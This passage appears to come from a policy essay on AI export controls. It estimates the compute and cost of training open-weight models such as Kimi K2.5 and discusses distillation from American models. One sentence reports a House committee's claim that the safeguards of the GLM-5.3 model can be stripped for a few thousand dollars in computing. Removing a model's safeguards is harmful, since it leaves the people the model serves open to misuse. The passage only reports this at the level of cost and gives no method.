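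But many people don't need to train a model from scratch, because they can download an open-weight model and modify it. According to the House committee, stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. At $2 per chip-hour, $3,000 rents eight chips for about eight days, which would not look unusual to a cloud provider.

New open-weight models don't need the largest clusters either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8×10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. On the assumptions used for the 10^26 run, that would take about 1,700 chips 100 days and cost $8 million. Kimi K2.5 scored only slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 came out five months earlier and, by a much more speculative estimate, took roughly 11 times as much computing. A data centre at the limit in November's export rule, with about 760 H100s,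 could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months.

But Chinese developers may depend partly on the companies they are catching up with, whereas Titan never needed its rivals' help to include a transaction they had refused. The House committee says much of the developers' apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. If so, better account checks at American providers could lengthen the gap by making it harder to collect those models' answers, and slower progress at the frontier would leave less to copy. Companies that can already train good models would still improve them on their own, and the committees haven't published an estimate of how much slower that would be.
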